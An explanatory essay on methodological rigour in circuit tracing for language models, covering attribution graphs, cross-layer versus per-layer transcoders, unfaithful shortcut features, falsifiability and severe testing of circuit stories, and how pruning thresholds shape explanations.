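# Researcher degrees of freedom and falsifiability in circuit tracing

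## What an attribution graph is and what makes a claim about it testable

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model produces a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe a trained neural network's computations in terms a person can follow. Researchers at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

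Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph, which is roughly a wiring diagram for a single prompt. An analyst uses the graph to write a circuit story, a short verbal account of the mechanism. The analyst must decide how much of the graph to keep, what its parts mean, which parts belong together, and which experiments would support that interpretation. Most of these decisions have several defensible answers, so a reader may reasonably wonder whether the evidence led to the story, or whether the analyst fitted a story to the evidence and then found experiments that agreed with it.

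### Making a circuit story

Most language models are transformers. They read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every possible next token a score, called a logit. The logits determine how probable each token is. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (feed-forward) layers process the information at each position.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate their method with an acronym. They gave an 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model presumably had not memorised its acronym. "DAG" is one token in the model's vocabulary, so the model had to choose all three letters in a single step.

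A model's neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce the output of the MLP layers from sparsely active features. A feature is a learned direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name. Training penalises both errors in the reproduction and too many active features. Their largest transcoder for this model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. It was a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Simpler designs would also work.

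The replacement model uses the transcoder's features in place of the original model's MLP layers. On a varied set of prompts, its most likely next token matched the original model's only half of the time. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run on that prompt, and add an error term wherever the transcoder missed something, so that the output matches the original exactly.

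That match is not evidence about the mechanism, because the error terms guarantee it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The local replacement model is behaviourally faithful by construction, but its explanatory faithfulness is an empirical question. From here on, "faithfulness" alone means explanatory faithfulness.

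The attribution graph describes the local replacement model at work on the one prompt. Its nodes are the active features (each at a particular token position), the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another. For an edge that starts at a feature *s* and ends at a node *t*, its weight is the activation of the source multiplied by the weight of the connection:

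A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

In a made-up example, a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, so the edge between them has a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The same connection has an edge weight of zero on any prompt where the "Digital" feature is inactive, which is one reason a graph holds only for its own prompt. The connection weight adds up the contributions of every linear path from source to target, whether directly through the layers or through attention heads. With everything else frozen, the edges into a feature sum to its total input, so the graph divides all of that input among its sources.

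This accounting depends on holding the attention patterns fixed, so the graph can show that information about "Digital" reached the final position, but not why the model moved it there. In the acronym prompt, for example, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suppose that it matters mainly by shaping attention. They may well be right, but this explanation can't be tested with the graph alone.

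The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. With the default settings, it removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by around a fifth. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

People do most of the remaining work. The analyst labels a feature after looking at the texts on which it is active and the tokens it promotes. The analyst then groups features. In the acronym prompt, three features are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, it matters only that the word starts with D, so the analyst merges the three into a supernode, a group of features treated as one unit under one label.

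The analyst can now write an account of how the model completes the acronym. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying that word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. Those features then activate features for larger pieces, such as "say DA_", and finally "say DAG", which raises the logit of the token "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in an acronym and that an N has already appeared. The graph also has direct edges from the word groups to the output, which a one-line summary leaves out.

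In the last step, the intervention, the researcher changes a feature's activation inside the original model and measures the effect. Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the activations in one supernode at a time by a steering factor of −1. Doing this to the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter. Intervening on "Digital" or on "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" group, as the proposed mechanism implies. They kept the attention patterns at their original values throughout, so these experiments, like the graph, miss any effect that works by changing those patterns.

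### What the authors claim for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues write that attribution graphs "provide hypotheses about mechanisms, which must be validated with perturbation experiments" (that is, interventions), because a graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. Lindsey and colleagues take the same position. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and their diagrams are subjective simplifications.

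This takes certain criticisms off the table. An analyst who wanders through a graph until a pattern appears is doing what one does to find a hypothesis, and it is no great discovery that the labels involve judgement. Nor does selecting the successes sink the individual claims. Lindsey and colleagues offer their cases as existence proofs, and a mechanism can be real on one prompt however many other prompts gave no clear picture. (The selection does rule out any inference from these cases to how often models have mechanisms this tidy.)

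But the same position makes an explanation depend almost entirely on the interventions that test it. The explanation is still a hypothesis if those interventions were weak, or if the analyst picked them because they agreed with it. Critics can fairly ask what the explanation rules out, which experiment could have contradicted it, and which choices came before the result. Lindsey and colleagues partly answer the last question by reporting that they fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions, and that they tried to run validation experiments only after settling on a case.

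### How choices shape a result

This debate began in psychology, where Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology*. It refers to the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data: whether to gather more observations, which ones to exclude, which measures to combine and which conditions to compare. Researchers rarely make all of these decisions in advance, and instead try alternatives and report what worked.

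To show how far this can go, Simmons and colleagues set out to support a false claim using real participants and legitimate statistics. They had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song, then asked for their birth dates. According to their analysis, the Beatles song had made people nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of .040, below the usual .05 significance threshold. They then ran simulations on random data to measure how four common freedoms affect the false-positive rate, which should be 5 per cent. Choosing between two outcome measures raised it to 9.5 per cent. Combining that choice with an optional extra round of data collection, an optional control for gender and the option to drop a condition raised it to 61 per cent.

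Researchers can do all of this in good faith. In roughly 30 articles, Simmons and colleagues found cut-offs for "too slow" a reaction time that ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Because no single cut-off was wrong, a researcher could honestly talk themselves into whichever one gave the better result.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem can arise without repeated attempts. A researcher may run only one sensible analysis, but would have run a different, equally sensible one had the data come out differently. In their notation, the reported result is T(y; φ(y)), where *y* is the data and φ stands for the analytic choices, which depend on *y*. Having run only one test is therefore no defence. One scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on mathematics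 problems set in different political contexts. An effect among men only would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, and so would an effect among women only, since women might be more sensitive to context.

The acronym explanation has forks of this sort. If the graph had shown strong edges from the three words to "say DAG", with no first-letter features in between, an analyst could have written that the model assembles the acronym in one step. The same kind of intervention, flipping "Digital" and seeing "DAG" become less likely, would have supported that explanation too. The broader claim that the model builds the acronym from the words is consistent with either graph.

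It is less clear how much of the statistical argument carries over to circuit tracing. The 61 per cent figure certainly doesn't, since it belongs to significance tests at the 5 per cent level, and circuit stories mostly don't rest on such tests. Gelman and Loken themselves say that many possible comparisons do little harm where effects are large and measurement error is small. Measurement error is small in interpretability because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, its observations are exact and its experiments perfectly repeatable. An analyst of attribution graphs is therefore unlikely to be fooled by noise in the ordinary sense. The danger is that, with hundreds of nodes to choose from and freedom to group and name them, the analyst will often be able to find some readable path from the prompt to the output, whether or not it is the path that matters most in the original model.

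A related charge is "hypothesising after the results are known", a practice Kerr (1998) named in *HARKing*. It means presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as though it had come before them. The usual analogy, which *The Costs of HARKing* retells, is a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn wall and then paints targets around the holes.

Every explanation of a circuit starts as a hypothesis formed after the results, because the analyst writes it to fit an output and a graph they have already seen. By Kerr's definition that isn't yet HARKing, which requires presenting such a hypothesis as if it had come before the results, and the Anthropic papers present their graphs as a source of hypotheses. It would become HARKing if an analyst ran the interventions, adjusted the explanation to suit them, and then reported that the interventions had confirmed it. How much harm HARKing does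 is disputed. *The Costs of HARKing* reviews twelve costs that Kerr listed and concludes that they are misconceived, have other causes, lack evidence, or do not account for what peer review and open data can catch.

### What it takes to fail

All these warnings concern how a claim is produced. Another tradition focuses on what could refute it. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) asked what separated Einstein's theory of gravitation from Alfred Adler's psychology, which every case seemed to confirm. If one man pushed a child into the water to drown it and another gave his life trying to save the child, Adler's theory could explain both acts by feelings of inferiority. Einstein's theory implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly shifted during an eclipse. Almost nobody would otherwise have expected this shift, and its absence would have refuted the theory.

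Popper concluded that confirmations are easy to find if you look for them, and that they should count only when they come from risky predictions, ones that would probably fail if the theory were false. A good theory rules things out, and the more it rules out, the better. Popper described two ways a theory can lose this quality. Its predictions can be so vague that they can hardly fail, like a fortune-teller's, or its supporters can rescue it after a failure by adding an assumption made for that purpose. Such a rescue is always possible, but it always lowers the theory's scientific standing.

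Falsifiability in this sense is now an explicit standard in interpretability, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi include it in their definition of the field. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that causal methods come closer to meeting it than the older practice of displaying heatmaps and visualisations, but that many causal claims still fall short. An intervention on a feature often changes several behaviours at once, and it may work on one input but not on a similar one. Several features may also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause. Their evidence comes mostly from sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders but reconstruct a model's activations rather than its computations, so it applies to circuit tracing only by analogy. Their requirements of a stable unit, predictable effects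 and clear criteria for success or failure still apply directly.

A falsifiable claim may still never have faced a serious test, however. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) argues that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test probably would have found a flaw, had there been one. If a method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim, whether or not the claim is true, Mayo calls the agreement "bad evidence, no test".

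Under the severity criterion, when a hypothesis was stated matters less than whether the procedure as a whole could have caught an error in it. Mayo holds that a test can sometimes be stringent even if it uses the same data that suggested the claim, and that stating a hypothesis in advance does not rule out bias. On this view, an analyst who finds an explanation in a graph and then tests it with a demanding intervention has better evidence than one who confirms a weak prediction made in advance.

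### Three separate complaints

The worry about fitted stories consists of three complaints, any one of which can apply to a circuit story without the others.

The simplest objection to a claim about a circuit is that no result could show it to be wrong. For example, it is hard to think of an intervention that would count against "the model combines information from the words to form the acronym." A more specific claim can also become untestable if the analyst explains away failed predictions. Suppose flipping "Digital" had left the letter D unchanged. The analyst could reply that a parallel path took over, or that the error terms or attention accounted for the letter. The Anthropic papers give good reason to think that all of these happen in language models, so the reply might be correct. But the analyst has to turn it into a testable prediction before it can support the claim. If a parallel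 path took over, then suppressing that path as well should remove the D.

Other explanations could be refuted, but not by the test that was run on them. The "say DAG" features got their label partly because they promote the token "DAG", so suppressing them makes "DAG" less likely whether the three letters came from three separate paths or from somewhere else. Some checks are even weaker. Lindsey and colleagues used an intervention technique under which certain direct effects on other features automatically agree with the graph. They call the validation in those cases trivial, so they give most weight to effects on the model's output.

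A harder test of the acronym story would replace the "Digital" features with those of another word, such as "Medical", and predict the output "MAG". Without the story, nobody would expect that output, and several other outcomes (no change, gibberish, a different acronym) would count against it. Lindsey and colleagues tested what Popper would call a risky prediction with a similar swap on another prompt, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as predicted.

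The remaining complaint is that the analyst chose the test after seeing the result. The explanation may be precise and the experiment demanding, but the reader sees only the version that worked. Checking a model against data it was not built on is normally a strong test. Mayo describes a cancer-treatment model at Duke University whose developers, according to a whistleblower, weakened this check by discarding more than half the samples and keeping only those that fitted the model best. When outside researchers repeated the check with the data properly separated, the model did no better than chance.

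Nothing in the Anthropic papers resembles that, but milder forms of selection are easy to see in them. In the acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues applied each intervention over the range of layers that suppressed the output most. This choice maximizes the apparent effect on "DAG". It does less to explain why a letter's features weaken along with those for its word, so the pattern across supernodes is better evidence here than the size of the drop. Lindsey and colleagues' rule of fixing labels and groupings first does not cover choices like this one.

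Each of these complaints needs a different fix. An explanation that rules nothing out has to be rewritten, because no further experiment can help it. If the test was too easy, the fix is a harder one, ideally one where a rival explanation would predict a different result. If the problem is selection, the experiment may already be good, but the reader needs a record of the choices made beforehand or the results under the settings that the analyst didn't choose.

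## Choosing the replacement model

Researchers choose the replacement model first, before they have a graph to look at. An attribution graph can contain only the features that the transcoder learned and the connections that its design allows. If the transcoder has no feature for an intermediate step, careful reading of the graph cannot recover that step. In at least one published case, two public transcoders for the same model led to nearly opposite accounts of how it completed the same sentence.

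### Three replacements for an MLP layer

The simpler alternatives to a CLT that Ameisen and colleagues mention are per-layer transcoders and the model's own neurons.

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has a separate set of features for each layer, and each feature writes only to the output of its own layer's MLP. If the model carries a concept through ten layers, the PLT may need ten features for it. A CLT feature can write to later layers too, with separate output weights for each. The CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from all layers up to ℓ:

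ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(ℓ′→ℓ) × a(ℓ′), summed over all ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

Here a(ℓ′) is the feature activations at layer ℓ′, and W(ℓ′→ℓ) is the weights with which those features write to layer ℓ. A PLT has only the ℓ′ = ℓ term. Thresholded neurons need no transcoder. The analyst keeps the neurons whose activation exceeds some threshold and sets the others to zero. These neurons are part of the original model, though each may still mix several concepts.

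CLTs exist because models write the same information at several layers. A transformer's layers all read from and add to a running total called the residual stream, which in many models grows with depth. Information from an early layer gets drowned out unless later layers write it again. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' PLT graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Their CLT graph has Copenhagen features at layer 1 and omits the later ones. This makes it much easier to read, and a single missing feature can no longer break the path. But the PLT graph also shows the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other. The CLT graph can't show this, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful here.

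On their measures, CLTs came out ahead. The 50 per cent match with the 18-layer model's top token comes from prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. They filtered out the easy tokens, so the match on ordinary text is presumably better. PLTs with the same total number of features matched less often, and thresholded neurons did much worse than either. The most quotable comparisons of the graphs themselves are these:

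| Measure | CLT | PLT | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | One prompt, a capital-city analogy |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | One prompt, ending in "telephone" |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | The same "telephone" prompt |

Path length is the average number of steps from the prompt to the output, weighted by influence. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The figures in the table describe single examples, but Ameisen and colleagues also averaged over 260 prompts, and the move from PLTs to CLTs again brought the largest improvement.

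The replacement score depends partly on path length, however, because some of the influence traced backwards from the output ends in an error node at every step. If 80 per cent survives each step, about 60 per cent (0.80^2.3) survives 2.3 steps. If 78 per cent survives each step, about 40 per cent survives 3.7 steps. These results are close to the two replacement scores in the table. The figures come from different prompts, so the agreement is partly luck, but a CLT's shorter paths could clearly account for most of its higher score. This calculation does not show whether the original model's paths are that short.

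### Why training rewards shortcuts

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) argues that the training objective favours short paths even when they are wrong.

Suppose the original model uses A to compute B in an early layer, and then uses B to compute C in a later one. A PLT needs an active feature in the later layer to write C there, so the graph will contain a node in that layer. In a CLT, the early feature that detects A and writes B can also write C directly into the later layer. If A predicts C well enough on the training text, both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, and the sparsity penalty determines which one the CLT learns.

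For each active feature, the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used is

λ × tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

where *a* is the feature's activation, λ and *c* are constants, and ‖W‖ is the length of all the feature's output weights joined into one long vector. To see the effect, set *a*, λ and *c* to 1, and suppose that each write needs output weights of length 1. Two features that make one write each cost 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52. One feature that makes both writes has weights of length √2, because lengths at right angles combine by Pythagoras, and it costs tanh(1.41), or 0.89. With five writes the comparison is 3.81 against 0.98. Some CLTs instead allow a fixed number of active features per token (the TopK design), and in those the additional writes cost nothing.

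A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to do the same job, so one would expect shortcuts to require extra features. Lange and colleagues accept this, but reply that once an early feature is active, letting it write to more places adds almost nothing to the sparsity penalty. The penalty also applies only to features that are active on a given token, so a dictionary with millions of features can hold very many special cases, provided that few of them are active at once.

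### A circuit with a known answer

To find out whether a CLT really takes the shortcut, Lange and colleagues built a tiny model by hand, so that they knew its mechanism in advance. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer, layer 0, has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

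ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second layer, layer 1, has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

When a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, both pairs differ, so e and g are 1 and f and h are 0. The second layer uses only these results and gives i = 1, which means "true". If b changes to 1, e and i both drop to 0.

They trained a CLT and a PLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed every activation perfectly. The PLT found the two steps. Its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and were active only when the answer was true. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features. Its eight working features, all in the first layer, acted as a lookup table. Four matched the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected a false XOR and cancelled the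 corresponding intermediate values.

A single feature can recognise a whole input. The sum a − b + c − d equals 4 for the input in the example and at most 2 for any other, so a feature with a threshold between 2 and 4 activates only for that input. An attribution graph built on this CLT would show the inputs leading directly to the answer, even though cutting the connection between the layers in the real model destroys the answer.

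The example proves that a CLT can reconstruct everything and still get the mechanism wrong, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. With two pairs of inputs, the lookup table needs four entries for the true cases, but with ten pairs it would need 1,024. Lange and colleagues say that such shortcuts may not be feasible in larger settings, which would force the CLT to represent the steps.

They therefore looked for traces of the same bias in real language models. In a CLT they trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while a matched PLT had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, nearly all the direct contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while in PLT graphs they were spread roughly evenly across layers. Different groups had trained the two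 Gemma transcoders, so the design may not be the only cause. More importantly, the pattern fits both the shortcut theory and a CLT working as intended, because a CLT that merged only genuine repetitions would also move activity towards the early layers by representing each repeated concept where it first appears.

### A transcoder with a memory of its own

PLTs cannot skip layers, but they can misrepresent the layer they replace. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a short note that its author calls very preliminary, gives an example with a single layer. The original model computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

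y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns this solution. Olah then made one input, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], appear in about 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detects p as a whole and produces the complete answer for it. The original model has no such feature and processes p like any other input.

The sparsity penalty is again responsible, because handling p correctly takes three active features, one for each non-zero input, while the memorised version takes only one. Olah found that memorised features appear when the data contain repetition and the training rewards sparsity, and that the product of the two determines how strongly they appear. A possible remedy is to train the transcoder to also match the layer's Jacobian, which describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in each input. In the toy problem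 this removed the memorised feature, though it left some others slightly distorted.

The transcoder's training text matters for any claim that a language model has memorised a passage. Such a passage usually appears many times in the model's training text, and probably many times in the transcoder's too. A feature that responds to the whole passage could therefore reflect memorisation by the model or by the transcoder.

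### One licence, two stories

The MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies much open-source software, includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Lange and colleagues used both kinds of transcoder to trace how Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell".

The PLT graph has two important supernodes in the late layers, at the word "or". One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs such as "edit", "build" and "install". Together they push the probability of "sell" to nearly 100 per cent. The verb-list supernode receives input from the verbs earlier in the list and from features for software and legal text. The "sell" supernode receives input from features that respond to the "and/or" construction and the licence context. It also has direct connections from words specific to the MIT licence,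 which may reflect memorisation. On this account, the model always uses its general grammar, and a few memorised associations correct the resulting prediction.

The CLT graph also has a group that promotes "sell", and a feature active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers that either identify individual words or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense group. An analyst with only this graph would conclude that the model has memorised the sentence.

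To test whether the present-tense features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. The features are clearly not specific to the MIT licence, although the nine misses suggest that "lists of present-tense verbs" describes them only loosely. Steering these features by a factor of −0.7 made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". The researchers then wrote their own licence, which Gemma could not have memorised. The same features were active, and steering again changed the predictions from the present tense to participles such as "publishing" and "licensing".

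The activation test is stronger evidence than the steering result. One of the two steered features is in the last of Gemma's 26 layers, where it directly raises the scores of present-tense verbs. Reversing it will favour "selling" over "sell" however the earlier layers arrived at the word. The steering result therefore shows that the feature's direction affects the output on both memorised and new text, but it doesn't show that general grammar normally produces "sell" in the licence.

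### What the disagreement can settle

Lange and colleagues do not claim to know which account is true. Gemma may in fact look the sentence up, in which case the CLT is right and the PLT shows an intermediate step that doesn't exist. In the abstract of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they still call the evidence from real language models preliminary. One critic said the case study may show only that this CLT missed one feature in the middle layers.

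Another reader wanted to see the toy CLT fail on new inputs, arguing that faithfulness matters only if it changes what we predict about unfamiliar cases. Such inputs are easy to find if we allow numbers other than +1 and −1. For example, when a = 3, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the original model gives e = 3, g = 0 and i = 2. But a − b + c − d is again 4, so the idealised lookup feature described above would respond as it did before and write e = 1, g = 1 and i = 1. The reader also proposed checking that the PLT does better on the same inputs, which perfect reconstruction of the original 16 does not guarantee.

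One author agreed that the test was worth running but objected to the definition, because two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods. Identical behaviour on all inputs therefore doesn't establish identical mechanisms. The same author said that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which the team could not yet explain. If CLTs tend to become lookup tables, they should do best on those sequences.

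The Copenhagen example also gives a good reason to use CLTs. Seven nodes for one persistent concept are inconvenient, and merging them by hand gives the analyst another opportunity to influence the interpretation. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs comparable to PLTs on some measures and better on others. The most obvious fix for CLTs, a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to, has not yet been shown to work. One practitioner who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3, a family of open models, saw little change in how active features were distributed across the layers.

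A user of either transcoder can also appeal to interventions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers read the effects of an intervention from the original model, so a bad substitute's predictions should tend to fail. How well this protection works depends on the intervention. In the XOR model, cancelling everything a lookup feature writes removes the answer under both accounts. Cancelling only what it writes to the first layer distinguishes the two accounts. The CLT's account predicts that the answer will survive, because the feature writes it separately, but in the original model the answer disappears.

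### Neurons and random seeds

Transcoders may invent or omit steps, which is a reason to trace circuits without them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons. This result is much more favorable to neurons than the 2025 results, in which thresholded neurons performed poorly.

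Part of the change comes from a fairer comparison. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons at each layer and trained a simple linear correction to their combined output. The resulting replacement model matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The correction was partly optimised for those predictions, which gave it an advantage over any transcoder trained only to reconstruct activations. They also found many features in 13 public transcoders that closely copy a single neuron. In late layers, these features typically account for about half or more of all feature activity.

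The other features are less dependable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of PLTs for one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run. With a million features, only 22,000 did (about 2 per cent), and features without a match accounted for more than 80 per cent of all feature activity. So an analyst who retrained the transcoder would get a graph of mostly different features. They might still interpret it the same way, since different features can get the same label, but they couldn't know that from a single transcoder.

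Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two public CLTs and found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron in its own layer. That would fit the worry about shortcuts, but a feature that correctly merged the work of several layers would not resemble a single neuron either. They treat the result as preliminary.

Neurons have no seed and no sparsity penalty, but they cannot represent everything an analyst may want to name. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. For about three-quarters of the phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while for neurons the share was close to zero. It is unclear how much this matters. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most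 about 1 per cent of sampled cases, which suggests that neurons are easier to interpret by what they write than by what activates them. But inneratom-ai (2026) measured in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* how many neurons a model must keep per token to preserve its predictions, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An analyst who chooses neurons for a large model avoids the transcoder's biases, but has to pick a threshold and then prune and group many more nodes.

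### Checks before trusting a graph

The easiest check is to trace the same prompt with a CLT and a PLT. If an intermediate step appears in only one of the graphs, researchers should report that in their explanation. Agreement between the graphs is reassuring but doesn't prove the step is real, because both transcoders were trained with a sparsity penalty and can memorise repeated text. A neuron graph is therefore a useful third comparison.

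Counting the active features in each layer also helps. If the transcoder has almost no active features in a layer where many of the model's own neurons are clearly active, that is a strong sign that the graph is missing part of the computation. A large surplus of active features in the early layers is weaker evidence, since legitimate merging also produces one. If the budget allows, retraining with another seed shows which features reappear. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend concentrating on those, and on features that match the computation of the layer they replace.

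The most direct test is to ablate the link between two layers. Suppose a CLT graph shows one early feature writing to layers 5 and 9. To check whether layer 9 depends on what layer 5 produced, the analyst runs the original model and removes layer 5's contribution from the input to layer 9's MLP, while leaving it in the residual stream for everything else. If layer 9 still writes what it did before, the two layers were contributing in parallel and the CLT was right to merge them. If layer 9's contribution vanishes, it depended on layer 5's output, and the CLT graph left out that intermediate step.

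Subtracting a direction is simple in the XOR model, because each value has its own. In a language model the directions overlap, and subtracting one can disturb others or put the MLP in a state that doesn't normally occur. The result is also ambiguous for chains like the Copenhagen one, where the later layers read the earlier layers' output but only repeat it. Breaking the link then weakens the signal even though the chain contains no new idea. Lange and colleagues suggest comparing what the two layers write. If both write in the same direction, the later layer is probably amplifying the earlier one. If the directions are nearly at right angles, the later layer has computed something new, which should have its own node in the explanation.

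## Pruning the graph

Once a researcher has chosen a replacement model and traced a prompt, an algorithm prunes the graph. The result still depends on the researcher's judgment, because the researcher decides how much of the graph to keep. A small change in that setting can reduce an explanation with two paths to one with a single path.

### From edge weights to a ranking

Ameisen and colleagues first drop the sign of every edge weight, so strong suppression counts as much as strong excitation. They then divide each weight by the total going into the same target, so that every node's inputs sum to 1.

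In a made-up graph, the output gets 0.6 of its input from node A and 0.4 from node B. A gets all its input from C, and B gets half from D and half from E. C, D and E have no inputs. C's influence on the output is the product of the weights along its path, 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. For D and E, it is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 each.

In a real graph many paths connect the same two nodes, and the algorithm adds them all up. If the matrix N holds the normalised weights, N² holds the strengths of all two-step paths, N³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

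N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. (Ameisen and colleagues call N "A" and the total "B".) If the graph has several candidate outputs, the algorithm averages over them, weighted by their probabilities.

The algorithm then ranks the nodes by influence and keeps them in order, starting with the most influential, until the next node would push their combined share of total influence above the threshold.

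| Node | Influence on the output | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 30% |
| C | 0.6 | 60% |
| B | 0.4 | 80% |
| D | 0.2 | 90% |
| E | 0.2 | 100% |

A threshold of 0.7 keeps only A and C, leaving one path, in which C activates A and A produces the output. A threshold of 0.85 adds B and a second path, but D and E are still missing, so B appears to have no input.

A second pass prunes the edges. It renormalises the inputs of the surviving nodes, scores each edge by its weight times the influence of its target, and by default keeps the edges that make up 98 per cent of the total score. After pruning at 0.7, A supplies all of the output's remaining input, and the 40 per cent that came from B no longer appears in the graph. On real prompts, the default settings typically keep about one edge in 500.

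Influence is a sensible way to rank nodes. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each active feature one at a time and measured how much the original model's output changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and much better than its activation.

### What the threshold is a percentage of

A threshold of 0.8 means something like "this graph explains 80 per cent of the behaviour", but only "very roughly speaking", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. The reading is rough because influences can count the same path more than once. In the made-up graph, they sum to 2.0 although the output receives only 1.0, because A and C each get full credit for the same path.

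Long paths therefore account for more of the total influence. Suppose C draws all its input from another node, which in turn draws all its input from one more. Each new node has an influence of 0.6, so the total rises to 3.2. B now brings the running share to 87.5 per cent instead of 80, so a threshold of 0.85 removes it, even though its contribution to the output has not changed. This affects comparisons between transcoders. PLT graphs contain chains of similar features, so the same threshold can remove a side path from a PLT graph and keep it in a CLT graph.

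Dropping the signs also has a drawback. If a node receives +10 from one source and −9 from another, its net input is 1, but the algorithm counts the second source as 47 per cent of the input. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. If B suppressed the output in the made-up graph, it would then have no influence and would be pruned at any threshold below 1.

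Pruning rules also differ in whether they keep the node that crosses the threshold. The published pseudocode leaves it out, whereas *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) takes the smallest set of top nodes that reaches the threshold. Under the second rule, a threshold of 0.7 already keeps B. One node hardly matters in a graph of several hundred, but it can matter a great deal in a small one.

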